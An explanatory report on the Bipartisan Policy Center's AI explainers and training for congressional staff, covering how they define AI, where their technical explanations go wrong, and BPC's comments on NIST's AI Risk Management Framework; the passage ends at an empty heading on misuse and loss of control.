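# The Bipartisan Policy Center's AI Explainers for Congress

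## What are the Bipartisan Policy Center's AI explainers, and how did they come about?

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that works with both parties in Congress. Since 2019 its staff have written about artificial intelligence (AI) for legislators and their aides, in web articles, slides, policy papers and comments to federal agencies. In 2024 BPC added AI 101, a training program for congressional staff. The body of work is small, and only part of it explains how AI works. Much of the rest consists of BPC's recommendations to Congress.

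The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) presents itself as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral reference service. Its *Presentation to Research America on AI* (2023), a slide deck for a medical research advocacy group, gives its mission as helping policymakers "work across party lines to craft bipartisan solutions" and lists negotiating policy among its tasks. Its technology staff covered eight subjects, including AI, data privacy, cybersecurity, broadband and space policy.

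An affiliate, BPC Action, does the lobbying. On its website, BPC Action calls BPC its "501(c)(3) partner", after the section of the tax code for charities, which may lobby only within limits. Broadly, BPC does the research and brings people together, and BPC Action takes requests to Congress. In December 2024, for example, BPC Action (2024) urged the leaders of both parties in the House to keep the chamber's AI task force going. The two organizations overlap in practice. They sometimes publish jointly, and BPC recruits the affiliate's interns under the label "Government Relations", as in its notice for the *BPC Action (Government Relations), Summer Internship*.

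Congressional aides often handle several subjects, and AI comes up in most of them. An aide who covers health will encounter it in medical device approvals and Medicare coverage rules without working on an "AI bill". The Wilson Center, a think tank, similarly wrote in *Technology Labs* that it offered seminars because staff advise members on digital policy every day. Word choice alone can change what a bill does. Under BPC's classification, a law on "machine learning", meaning programs fitted to data instead of written rule by rule, would cover ad targeting, speech transcription and self-driving cars. An aide who thinks the term means only chatbots will misjudge whom the law affects.

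### The Hurd–Kelly initiative

BPC's work on AI grew out of a partnership with two House members, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican and former CIA officer, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. Hurd had chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, Kelly had been its senior minority member, and they had held hearings on AI there in 2018. In October 2019 Hurd announced that the two would work with BPC on a national AI strategy. *BPC Announces New AI Initiative* named four areas: American leadership in research and adoption, regulation that protects fairness and privacy without stifling innovation, a skilled workforce, and norms that protect national and economic security. Kelly said the country was "woefully underprepared for this technological revolution", according to *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center*, from the engineers' society ASME.

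BPC then held about half a dozen meetings with more than 80 organizations and individuals, as Jason Grumet, its president at the time, recalled at BPC's August 2020 event, *An AI National Strategy for Congress*. BPC's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* lists a broad range of advisers, from Google, Amazon and Palantir to the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. BPC states there that being listed does not mean endorsement.

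Four white papers followed in July and August 2020. The first, on the workforce, came out on July 23 with 25 recommendations, most of them addressed to particular committees or agencies. BPC wanted Congress to open Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, to AI job training, and to set up training savings accounts funded by both workers and employers. These details come from *As Congress pushes ‘piecemeal’ AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020), a *National Journal* article republished by Rep. Robin Kelly's office. The article also warned that the recommendations could get lost among Washington's many AI commissions and white papers. Hurd's approaching retirement added to that risk.

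BPC wrote the national security paper with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The two organizations called for strict export controls to keep sensitive technology from China and other competitors, according to BPC's *New Report Calls for Prioritizing National Security in AI Development*. BPC wrote the research paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and their main request amounted to doubling federal funding for AI research, according to a news summary on i360Gov. The last paper dealt with the ethical issues of fairness, bias and privacy. In that paper, BPC also asked policymakers to raise public awareness of AI, according to its release *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics*, and BPC later took on that job itself, at least for Congress.

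The papers were for people who already wanted to act on AI, and the groups behind them overlapped with the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and the commission's chair, opened the August event. He noted that his commission's thinking closely matched BPC's and attributed this to "either common wisdom or common delusion, hopefully common wisdom". He then pointed out that two of his commissioners were associated with CSET and CNAS, BPC's partners on the papers. Because of this overlap, the agreement is weaker evidence that the shared views are right than it would be if the two efforts were independent.

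### House Resolution 1250

Hurd and Kelly turned the work into a concurrent resolution, which needs the agreement of both chambers, and introduced it on September 16, 2020. ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* shows no action after that day. On December 4 they tried again with H.Res. 1250, a simple resolution, which needs only the House's agreement. ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* shows that the House agreed to it by unanimous consent four days later. FedScoop's *Hurd and Kelly’s national AI strategy resolution passes House* correctly describes the passage as unanimous, in the sense that no member objected rather than that all 435 voted yes.

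*H. Res. 1250* (2020) is a nonbinding resolution expressing "the sense of the House" of Representatives that five principles should guide a national AI strategy: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research and development, and a fifth that combines ethics, reduced bias, fairness and privacy. The last four are the subjects of BPC's four papers. FedScoop counted 78 actions under those four headings, including crisis communications with China and Russia to lower the risk of escalation involving AI systems, and grants for ethics courses in computer science.

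On the House floor, both sponsors acknowledged BPC's role in the resolution. Hurd, in the Congressional Record (2020), described almost a year of work on the guidelines with policy experts, stakeholders and BPC. Kelly (2020), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, called the resolution the culmination of more than a year's work with BPC. BPC's staff later wrote a lesson on what AI is that quoted the resolution's definition next to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but did not mention that BPC had helped bring the resolution about.

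### From policy papers to lessons

In early 2021, BPC followed with *Advancing AI*, a short guide for the new Congress and administration. It is part explainer and part policy advice. It opens with the definition of AI from a 2018 defense law, gives a few everyday examples such as movie recommendations, and then covers what government should do about data, regulation and trust.

BPC's *AI 101* is the first piece clearly meant mainly to teach. It is a web explainer on AI, machine learning, neural networks and deep learning that uses a roommate's burrito order as its running example. It has no byline or date, but its contents suggest when it was written. It must be later than December 2020, because it cites H.Res. 1250. It uses the OECD's definition of AI from before the November 2023 revision. Its forecast that half of experts expect general AI before 2061 appears to come from a 2022 survey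 of AI researchers. It was therefore most likely written in late 2022 or 2023, around the release of ChatGPT or shortly after.

By October 2023 BPC's staff were teaching the material in person. The Research America deck covers the history of AI since 1956 and a page of definitions, then Congress, the states and the federal agencies. Staff presented it the day after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. They counted about 43 AI bills introduced or reintroduced in that Congress and more than 190 in state legislatures that year.

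### The AI 101 program

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) launched the training program in early 2024, probably in March. It promised a website with on-demand workshops and teaching materials, and a first live workshop the following month. Participants were to learn the history of AI, its common terms, and how to tell AI from machine learning and data from "big data". Google was the lead sponsor.

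Tom Romanoff, then director of BPC's technology project, said the aim was to give a base of knowledge to congressional staff who do not necessarily work on AI legislation, according to The Hill's *Bipartisan Policy Center to launch Google-backed ‘AI 101’ for Congress*. BPC planned four workshop "pillars" but announced a subject only for the first, AI fundamentals. It meant to choose the focus of the later sessions from the questions staff asked in the first. That is a sensible way to teach busy people, but it means we cannot tell from the launch announcement what the full course contained. BPC also planned to publish new research and polls on the website, ai101.org.

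BPC developed the curriculum with guidance from several universities, and named Carnegie Mellon as one of them. Carnegie Mellon staff had already prepared a set of slides for Congress, *ML/AI 101 for congress* (2019). One slide notes that four engineers might call the same speech-recognition project "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", a "neural network" or "deep learning" and all mean the same thing. BPC's article addresses the same confusion, but neither institution has said that BPC used the slides.

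Romanoff also hoped to try some workshops at the state level later in 2024 or in 2025. A version for state legislators soon followed on May 17, 2024, when he and a colleague, Julia Harris, led an hour-long session on AI and health care in Quebec City for a task force of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2024). Of the twenty slides, published as NCSL's *AI 101*, only four or five deal with AI in general. The others cover the law and uses in health care, such as a system at Duke's hospitals that checks patient data every five minutes for signs of sepsis. BPC's staff told the legislators that more than 50 state bills on AI in health stressed transparency and over 40 proposed a task force.

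The best-documented AI 101 workshop is the Quebec session, which was not for Congress. For the congressional sessions, there is a rough total of staffers but no list of sessions. In *Eight Considerations to Shape the Future of AI Governance*, a late 2025 article partly copied in Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Policy Center notes*, BPC wrote that it had "briefed and engaged hundreds of Hill staffers" through AI 101. "Engaged" could cover someone who sat through a whole workshop or someone who came to a reception, and the figure does not show whether all four pillars took place.

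It is also unclear whether the program still runs in 2026. BPC has not announced its end, but there is no public sign of a new AI 101 workshop this year. Others have been teaching the same audience. MIT scheduled a one-hour briefing for House and Senate staff on April 17, 2026, also called "AI 101". It was to cover how developers train generative models (systems that produce new text, images or code) and how those models fail. Stanford HAI planned its three-day *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* for August on the Stanford campus.

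### Sorting the material

BPC's labels don't reliably show which pieces are lessons. Its website files some of its comments to federal agencies under "explainer", the same word the AI 101 article uses for itself. When an agency asks for public views, BPC replies with what it wants the agency to do, as it did on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These comments argue for a position, so they are not the neutral introduction a new aide might expect. The main pieces fall into these groups.

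| Date | Piece | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2020 | Four white papers with Hurd and Kelly | Policy recommendations |
| Early 2021 | *Advancing AI* | Part lesson, part recommendations |
| Probably late 2022 or 2023 | AI 101 article | Teaching text |
| October 2023 | Research America deck | Slides |
| May 2024 | NCSL slides | Slides |
| 2024 or later | Blog post on AI literacy | Teaching text |
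| 2025 | Submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan | Comments to government |
| Late 2025 | *Eight Considerations* | Policy recommendations |
| July 2026 | One-pager on learning and work | Policy recommendations |

BPC's blog post *Navigating the Future* argues for AI literacy among the general public and cites the AI 101 program as an example of academia, government and industry working together. Because it mentions the program, the post must date from 2024 or later. The Quebec deck is the last lesson with a firm date. BPC's dated work on AI since then has been about policy, such as *Eight Considerations*, which covers preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

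The newest piece, the one-pager *Learning and Working in the Age of AI*, continues in that direction. BPC and BPC Action published it together on July 23, 2026, with a longer issue brief. It cites a survey in which nearly 70% of American employers reported difficulty finding qualified workers, and it makes seven recommendations, including a National Talent Council modeled on the National Security Council and savings accounts for training, an idea already in the 2020 workforce paper. Most of the recommendations would make sense even if AI did not exist, and the two organizations concede that students were leaving school without basic skills long before the AI boom. The recommendation on AI literacy is that schools and employers make sure people know what AI is, how to use it and how to interpret its outputs, but the one-pager does not explain any of the three.

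## How do they define AI, and are the explanations correct?

The Bipartisan Policy Center's (BPC) fullest explanation of what AI is remains its AI 101 article, *AI, Machine Learning, Neural Networks, and Deep Learning*. BPC wrote it for readers who want to skip the mathematics, and most of it is correct. But it gets one step of machine learning wrong, parts of it are out of date, and it mentions chatbots only once, as an example of deep learning.

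### Four definitions of AI

BPC warns that AI has no universally accepted definition, then gives four. The OECD's definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The State Department uses nearly the same words, taken from a 2020 law. House Resolution 1250, which grew out of BPC's work with Hurd and Kelly, describes AI as a computer's ability "to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence". John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, called AI "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines".

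BPC remarks that governments use similar language to define AI, but a system, an ability and a science are different kinds of thing. Congress can require a company to test a system and can fund a science, but it is hard to see how it would regulate an ability. The U.S. House of Representatives did not try to, and put its sentence, which begins "In general", among the resolution's findings. The comparison with human intelligence also shifts over time, since a pocket calculator can now multiply large numbers, which once took a clever person.

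Of the four, only the 2020 law binds anyone in the United States. BPC calls it the National Artificial Intelligence Act, omitting the word "Initiative". More importantly, BPC quotes only the first of the definition's two sentences, perhaps following the State Department. Under the second sentence, as given in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), AI systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to work out options. Without that sentence, the definition could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. An aide who copied BPC's version into a bill might write a much broader law than intended. The Mercatus Center's *What Is AI?* (2024), a guide from a free-market think tank, quotes both sentences and explains the main phrases.

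After BPC's article was published, the OECD added "content" to its definition's list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that produce text, images or video. According to the OECD, content already technically counted as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the old wording covered ChatGPT too.

Another change, which probably matters more, is that the new definition allows "explicit or implicit" objectives, while the old one required "human-defined" ones. The wording changed because nobody writes out a chatbot's objectives in full. The chatbot acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. Legislators will run into both versions. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, quotes the US law with the older phrase and then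 the OECD's new text.

### The nesting dolls

BPC compares the field to a set of nesting dolls. AI is the largest doll, followed by machine learning, neural networks and deep learning, each inside the one before. This matters to legislators because a law on machine learning also covers neural networks and deep learning, but leaves out any AI that does not learn from data.

The picture is correct, but BPC gives no example of AI that does not learn. Its table of uses lists only programs that learn, and the entry for AI in general is "All of the above". BPC could have included an expert system, which combines a store of facts about a subject with logical rules for applying them, as SUNY Geneseo's *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Neural Networks* page explains. One example is MYCIN, which BPC listed in its 2024 slides as an early AI system for infectious diseases. People wrote MYCIN's rules,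 in the form "if the bacterium looks like this and the patient has that history, suspect this infection", and the program did not learn them from patient records.

If Congress required agencies to explain any benefits decision in which they use machine learning, an agency that cut off benefits using hundreds of hand-written rules would not have to explain its decisions, however bad the rules were. If the bill used the term "AI" instead, it would probably cover that agency, depending on the definition. The OECD includes knowledge-based approaches among AI techniques. Under the US law, a lawyer could argue that an expert system isn't AI because people built its model, rather than "automated" analysis. BPC's quotation omits the sentence that supports this argument.

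Aspen Digital's AI 101 (2023) puts the ghosts in Pac-Man on a separate branch from machine learning because programmers specified how each ghost chases the player. BPC could also have made this distinction in one line. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawmakers have to define AI broadly enough that the definition still applies as AI changes, but narrowly enough that people know whom the law affects.

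### The roommate's burrito

BPC's example starts with a roommate who says at 6:15 pm that they are craving a burrito, on an evening when a Mexican restaurant they love delivers for free. You predict that they will order one, giving weight to the time and to what they said, but none to the color of their shirt. A machine learning program has to find such weights from records of past evenings.

In BPC's account, the program first divides the records into training data and testing data. It might begin with a model in which shirt color counts most. It compares that model's predictions with what happened on the evenings in the testing data, changes the weights, and repeats this until it has learned that shirt color does not matter.

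This explains weights very well, but it gets the use of the test data wrong. A program should adjust its weights on the training data alone. It makes predictions, measures the error, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers who want to compare several models do so on a third portion of the records, the validation data. They should not use the test data until the end, because it is meant to show how the model does on evenings that had no influence on it.

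When many rules are tested, a useless one can score well by chance. Suppose 20 rules each predict "burrito" or "no burrito" by flipping a coin, and each is tested on 20 evenings. To score at least 70%, a rule must be right on at least 14 evenings. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes of 20 coin flips, 60,460 give that many correct predictions, so each rule has a 5.8% chance. The chance that all 20 rules fall short is 0.942 to the power of 20, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. With 100 rules it is 99.7%, and it would be higher still with the "countless simulations" BPC describes.

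The developer could then keep the best rule and advertise 70% accuracy, although it will be right only half the time on new evenings. Testing it on 20 more evenings would usually expose the problem, since it has only a 5.8% chance of scoring at least 70% again. If a company tells a hearing that its system is 95% accurate, a member should ask whether the developers also used the test cases while building it. Someone who learned the subject from BPC's article would think that doing so was normal practice.

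BPC also uses "algorithm" loosely, as another name for the model. The Mercatus Center defines an algorithm as any series of steps for a task, even a recipe for pot roast, and a model as the result of training. A bill on "algorithms" could therefore cover nearly all software.

The burrito example also covers only supervised learning, in which every past evening comes with the right answer. BPC's 2024 slides mention unsupervised learning, where the program looks for patterns without such answers. Neither covers reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used to develop its strategies for the board game Go by playing against itself.

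### Hidden layers

BPC describes a neural network as a program that makes new variables out of the original ones and calls the new set a "hidden layer". This is a fair description, and the burrito example can show why a hidden layer helps. Suppose the roommate orders only on rainy weeknights and dry weekends. No way of weighting rain and the day of the week separately will predict the orders, because rain makes an order more likely on weeknights and less likely on weekends. A network can create one hidden variable for "rainy weeknight" and another for "dry weekend", then predict an order when either is true.

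Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of the inputs, put through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without that function, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs, which a single layer could do.

BPC defines deep learning as a neural network with "three or more hidden layers", but engineers have not agreed on a number. SUNY's *Appendix D*, a glossary in an online textbook, requires "at least three layers", which could mean one hidden layer if the count includes the input and output. The University of Rhode Island's *Glossary of AI Terms* uses "many layers", and the glossary of Harvard's Belfer Center gives no layer count. BPC's number is harmless as a rule of thumb, but in a statute it would create a loophole, because a company could build a network with two very large hidden layers and argue that the law did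 not apply.

### When will general AI arrive?

BPC distinguishes narrow AI, which has trouble outside the area its designers intended, from general AI, which does well outside it. It then cites "a recent survey of experts", evidently the 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which half gave a date before 2061 for human-level AI and 90% gave a date within 100 years. Both figures appear in nearly the same words in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023).

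That survey was about machines that outperform people at every task, but BPC's own definition of general AI is much easier to meet. A chatbot that writes code, translates and solves arithmetic problems already does well at many things outside its original training, so one could argue that general AI in BPC's sense is partly here. The article pairs this definition with a forecast about far more capable machines, and a reader could easily conclude that Congress has decades to prepare.

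The forecast is also out of date. When researchers repeated the survey in 2023, the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that general AI exists. It defined general AI as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050.

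The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an open online survey, gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, so that figure mostly reflects people with a strong interest in the subject. Because the surveys asked different people different questions, their dates do not form a trend, but 2061 should no longer be presented alone as the expert view.

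### Slips in the slides

The October 2023 slides are less careful than the article. The Bipartisan Policy Center dates the launch of "ChatGPT 3" to February 2023, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026), and GPT-3 was an earlier model. The timeline puts the "birth of machine learning" in 1997 but lists the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, under 1957. Another slide includes "theory of mind" and "self aware" among four types of AI without marking those two as hypothetical.

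The definitions slide is the weakest. BPC explains both neural networks and deep learning as a method, "inspired by the human brain", of teaching computers to handle data. The deep learning entry adds a sentence about complex patterns but omits layers, so the audience could not have told the two apart from the slide. The presenters may have explained the difference aloud.

The 2024 slides for state legislators are shorter and have fewer errors. But they describe AI as "prediction machines with a lot of data". That description doesn't fit MYCIN, the system on the next slide, which worked from hand-written rules.

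### Generative AI and foundation models

The nesting dolls sort AI by technique, so they leave out "generative AI" and "foundation model," two terms that became common after ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a primer of about two pages, defines generative AI by its output, as models that create new text, images, video, code or music rather than classify data or make decisions. It defines foundation models by their range of use, as models trained on large and varied data that their developers or others can then adapt to many tasks. A system can be generative, a foundation model, both or neither.

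| System | Technique | Generative? | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Hand-written rules | No | No |
| Facial recognition program | Deep learning | No | No |
| Small network that only composes folk tunes | Neural network | Yes | No |
| Broad image model that hospitals and mapmakers adapt to sort pictures | Deep learning | No | Yes |
| GPT models | Deep learning | Yes | Yes |

The difference changes what a bill does. A labeling rule for generative AI would cover the folk tunes but not facial recognition. A rule for foundation models would mostly affect the few companies that build them and, through those companies, the many products that depend on the models. The Congressional Research Service points out that fixing bias in a foundation model can help every product built on it, and that a security flaw in the model can spread to those same products.

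A search turned up no separate Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) explainer on generative AI or foundation models. BPC's blog post on AI literacy gives "data, algorithms, and machine learning" as examples of key terms, which would have been equally suitable examples in 2015.

An aide should read the CRS primer for this part of the subject. It explains that older networks for text lost track of context over long passages and were slow to train. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which uses a technique called attention to work out how words affect each other even when they are far apart. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text. The primer also covers false answers, attacks that bypass a model's safety rules, and the "reasoning models" of late 2024, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

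The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also dates and revises its work. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came out in June 2023, and the April 2025 text is the fifth version. That version is now well over a year old, and companies have replaced the models it names. Its explanation of training is also weaker than BPC's. It consists of a sentence about "repeatedly tweaking these parameters", which will mean little to anyone who has not first read something like the burrito example.

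### Does explainability cost accuracy?

BPC makes its most political claim in the passage on neural networks. A network can become more accurate by using hidden variables that nobody can interpret, so its owner may have to choose between an accurate "black box" and a less accurate model that people can understand. BPC grants that this trade-off "does not always exist", but says that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy in some cases and that such regulations "may negatively impact commercial activity and stifle innovation".

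For some tasks, BPC is clearly right. Nobody has found a short, readable set of rules that recognizes faces or transcribes speech as well as a deep network. If a law allowed only models that a person could follow step by step, it would rule out the best systems for these tasks, and patients or drivers could be worse off.

The claim is much weaker for data in tables, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and missed payments. A simple points system often predicts about as well as a neural network on such data, and people can check it. Suppose a hospital's records show that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die, because doctors always send them straight to intensive care. A model fitted to those records will treat asthma as a sign of low risk. A doctor can find and remove that error in a readable model, but in a black box it may go unnoticed until the hospital sends an asthma patient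 home. So the readable model may make better decisions even if it scores slightly worse on old records.

Laws can also mean different things by an explanation. A law could require a fully readable model, or only the main reasons for a decision, which American lenders already have to give people they turn down. A company can often meet the weaker requirement without changing its model, although reasons worked out afterwards may not match what the model did. BPC doesn't distinguish between these requirements or their drawbacks.

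Earlier in the article, BPC says that biased or malformed systems show the need for "proper deployment and regulation", so it does not oppose regulation in general. But explainability is the only specific requirement it discusses, and it mentions only the drawbacks. Engineers can test the accuracy claim case by case, but BPC offers no evidence that lower accuracy would lead to less innovation. The Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Guide* (2024) also warns against stifling innovation, but it adds that opaque systems can lead to unintended consequences and low public trust.

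The Congressional Research Service attributes the same worry about innovation to opponents of broad regulation. It also reports the opposing view, that regulation can help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty and building trust, and notes that some analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. A new aide who reads only BPC's article gets the opponents' argument in the middle of an explanation of neural networks, and may well mistake it for a technical fact.

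## How do they present AI risk and the NIST framework?

BPC has written more about AI risk in letters to federal agencies than in its lessons. It sent three of the letters to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, while the agency was writing its AI Risk Management Framework. The last was *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022), one of the comments that BPC's website classifies as explainers.

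### The NIST framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which also contains the legal definition of AI. NIST published it in January 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organizations of any size that build, buy or use AI.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It lists seven traits of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability come first, since a system that doesn't do its job can't be trustworthy in other ways. The traits can conflict. NIST gives the example of accuracy and interpretability, a trade-off BPC also stresses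 in its AI 101 article. NIST leaves the choice to each organization but asks it to justify that choice openly.

The practical part of the framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a state agency wants an AI system to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent, with staff holding payment on flagged claims until someone checks them.

"Govern" concerns the whole agency. Under it, the agency names the officials who answer for its AI systems, trains the staff who use them, keeps a list of the systems and decides how much risk it will accept.

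In "Map", staff write down the purpose of this particular system, whom it affects and what harm its errors would do. A missed fraud costs the agency money, while a wrong flag may leave an honest family unable to pay the rent. The agency then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Under "measure", the agency tests the system before launch and regularly afterwards. If 100 of 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, the system might flag 90 of those along with 5% of the 9,900 honest claims. That 5% is 495 claims, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest. The system still classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be correct for 99%. NIST therefore wants organizations to look at false positives and false negatives as well as overall accuracy.

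Under "manage", the agency acts on the results. It could keep paying people while it checks their claims, or go back to having staff check claims at random. NIST asks organizations to consider alternatives without AI, to make someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't work as intended, and to tell affected people about errors.

NIST does not say how many wrongly delayed claims are too many. The agency could follow every step of NIST's framework, accept 495 a month, and truthfully say that it uses the framework. The closest NIST comes to setting a limit is to say that if severe harm is already happening or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk, but the organization itself judges whether it has reached that point.

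### Revision since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. In August 2026, NIST's web edition, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

The main text of version 1.0 contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change", although it recommends that organizations assess the environmental impact of training models. The order would affect "govern" more, because one of its six categories covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. The benefits agency's test for unfair results is a separate item under "measure", so NIST could delete the workforce category and keep the test.

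At NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. In 2026 NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

### What BPC asked NIST to change

BPC first replied to a request for information from NIST, most likely in 2021. The strongest part of its *Response to NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* is its discussion of errors. A system that looks for cancer in MRI scans can wrongly flag a healthy patient or miss a tumor, and a single accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight. BPC asked NIST to have organizations analyze the consequences of each kind of error.

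It also pointed out that measures of fairness can be incompatible, and asked NIST to say which measure suits which use. Suppose the benefits system also screens claims in a second region, where 500 of 10,000 are fraudulent, and again catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. Honest people run the same risk of a wrong flag in both regions, which seems fair. But a flag is correct 49% of the time in the second region and only 15% in the first, so flagged people in the first region have good reason to complain if investigators treat every flag alike. When fraud rates differ between regions, an imperfect system can't have the same catch rate, rate of wrong flags and reliability of a flag in both.

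In the same response, BPC called explainable AI a crucial tool for finding bias, a much more favorable view than in the AI 101 article. It also wanted Congress to use its yearly scorecard on agencies' computer systems to check that they apply the framework, which would have put some pressure on agencies to follow a voluntary document. BPC mistakenly describes NIST's 2020 privacy framework as the previous version of the risk framework.

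BPC commented on NIST's first draft in April 2022 in its *Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework Draft*. It found a contradiction between NIST's statements that risks could be positive and that trust falls as risk rises. BPC asked for clear definitions of risk, impact and harm, and warned that companies might need stronger incentives to use a voluntary framework. It also noted that the draft gave no criteria for when a risk is too great. It compared this with the European Union's proposed bans on some AI systems, but declined to endorse either approach.

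In September 2022, Pesner, Neschke and Soroushian commented on the second draft in *Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*. They argued that developers can't easily tell when their systems are "safe" or "fair", even though nobody opposes those words. They wanted NIST to put concrete questions into the main text, taken from existing impact assessments such as the Canadian government's. As evidence, they cited a study by Open Loop, a policy program backed by Meta, in which most of the participating companies had looked only at faults in the design and operation of their systems and overlooked wider effects on people.

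| BPC's request | Round | NIST's final text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish kinds of error | First | Yes, with false positives and false negatives |
| Match fairness measures to uses | First | No, it only says that standards of fairness vary |
| Clear up the meaning of "risk" | April 2022 | Mostly, by speaking of "negative risk" where it means harm |
| Standardize how to measure risk | April 2022 | No, it says there is no consensus on methods |
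| Give affected people a way to report problems | April 2022 | Yes, and a way to appeal |
| Say who audits a system | April 2022 | Partly: in-house experts who did not build it, outside assessors, or both |
| Include impact-assessment questions | September 2022 | No, it recommends assessments in general terms |
| Add a responsibility category to "manage" | September 2022 | No, accountability is under "govern" |

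NIST mostly accepted BPC's requests that left organizations free to decide for themselves, and turned down those that would have committed it to a particular measure or list of questions. The table can't show how much influence BPC had, because others may well have made the same points at NIST's three workshops or in comments on its concept paper and two drafts.

NIST conceded that using the framework would not by itself provide incentives. BPC nevertheless welcomed the framework in its *BPC Statement on NIST AI RMF Launch*, calling it a key step forward on "bias, fairness, privacy, security, and more" and promising to promote it.

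### Impact assessments

BPC's interest in impact assessments, which are structured reviews of the harm an AI system might do and to whom, goes back to the 2020 national strategy. The experts who advised on the strategy disagreed about impact assessments more than any other subject, so in 2022 BPC held four meetings, one each with people from universities, civil society, government and industry. It reported the results in *Six Takeaways from Experts on AI Impact Assessments*.

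According to BPC, all four groups wanted to try voluntary rules before binding ones. They wanted assessment to continue after the first document, to cover more than accuracy, and to fit the particular use. They also wanted people from outside computer science to take part, and developers to look for bias starting with the first training data.

BPC's best example is a health company that uses past spending as a stand-in for need when predicting which patients may end up in the emergency room. If Black patients have spent less than equally sick white patients, the system will rank them as healthier and they will get less help. An accuracy test may miss this, because the system may predict spending very well. An assessment of who could lose out is more likely to find it. BPC's other evidence is weaker. BPC repeats a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85% of AI systems would fail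 through 2022, without checking whether they did.

The groups also had different priorities. Industry wanted regulators to rely on outside audits and certification before issuing binding rules. The academics put more weight on civil rights safeguards, and complained that too much of the investment in computing power and data was private. Government staff wanted a voluntary American approach, distinct from the European one. The civil society panel asked for guidance and education, and wanted the assessments to strengthen a company's internal checks rather than expose it to more liability.

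If a plaintiff can use every doubt that an employee writes down, employees will write down fewer doubts. But if a bad assessment has no consequences, the health company could record the danger to Black patients, file the document and launch the system anyway. BPC doesn't say how to avoid both outcomes. Its list of ten unanswered questions also includes which uses count as high-risk and who should decide. Congress could hardly require assessments for high-risk systems without settling that.

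BPC's position had shifted somewhat by June 2023, when it wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The letter, *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, reported that the spread of generative AI had led experts in several sectors to want legislation sooner. BPC now recommended laws with broad requirements to protect civil rights, along with detailed agency rules and voluntary standards. It wanted stricter requirements for high-risk uses, but not so strict that they would prohibit uses with large benefits. It also wanted a federal privacy law that treated carefully the data developers need to test for bias. A company can't easily check whether its system treats racial groups differently if it isn't allowed to process data on race.

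The letter also makes BPC and NIST look more independent of each other than they were. BPC quotes its earlier comments as saying that risk rules should be consistent with other approaches and "law- and regulation-agnostic". BPC had copied those words into its first response from NIST's list of goals for the framework, without adding anything.

### Misuse, dangerous capabilities and loss of control

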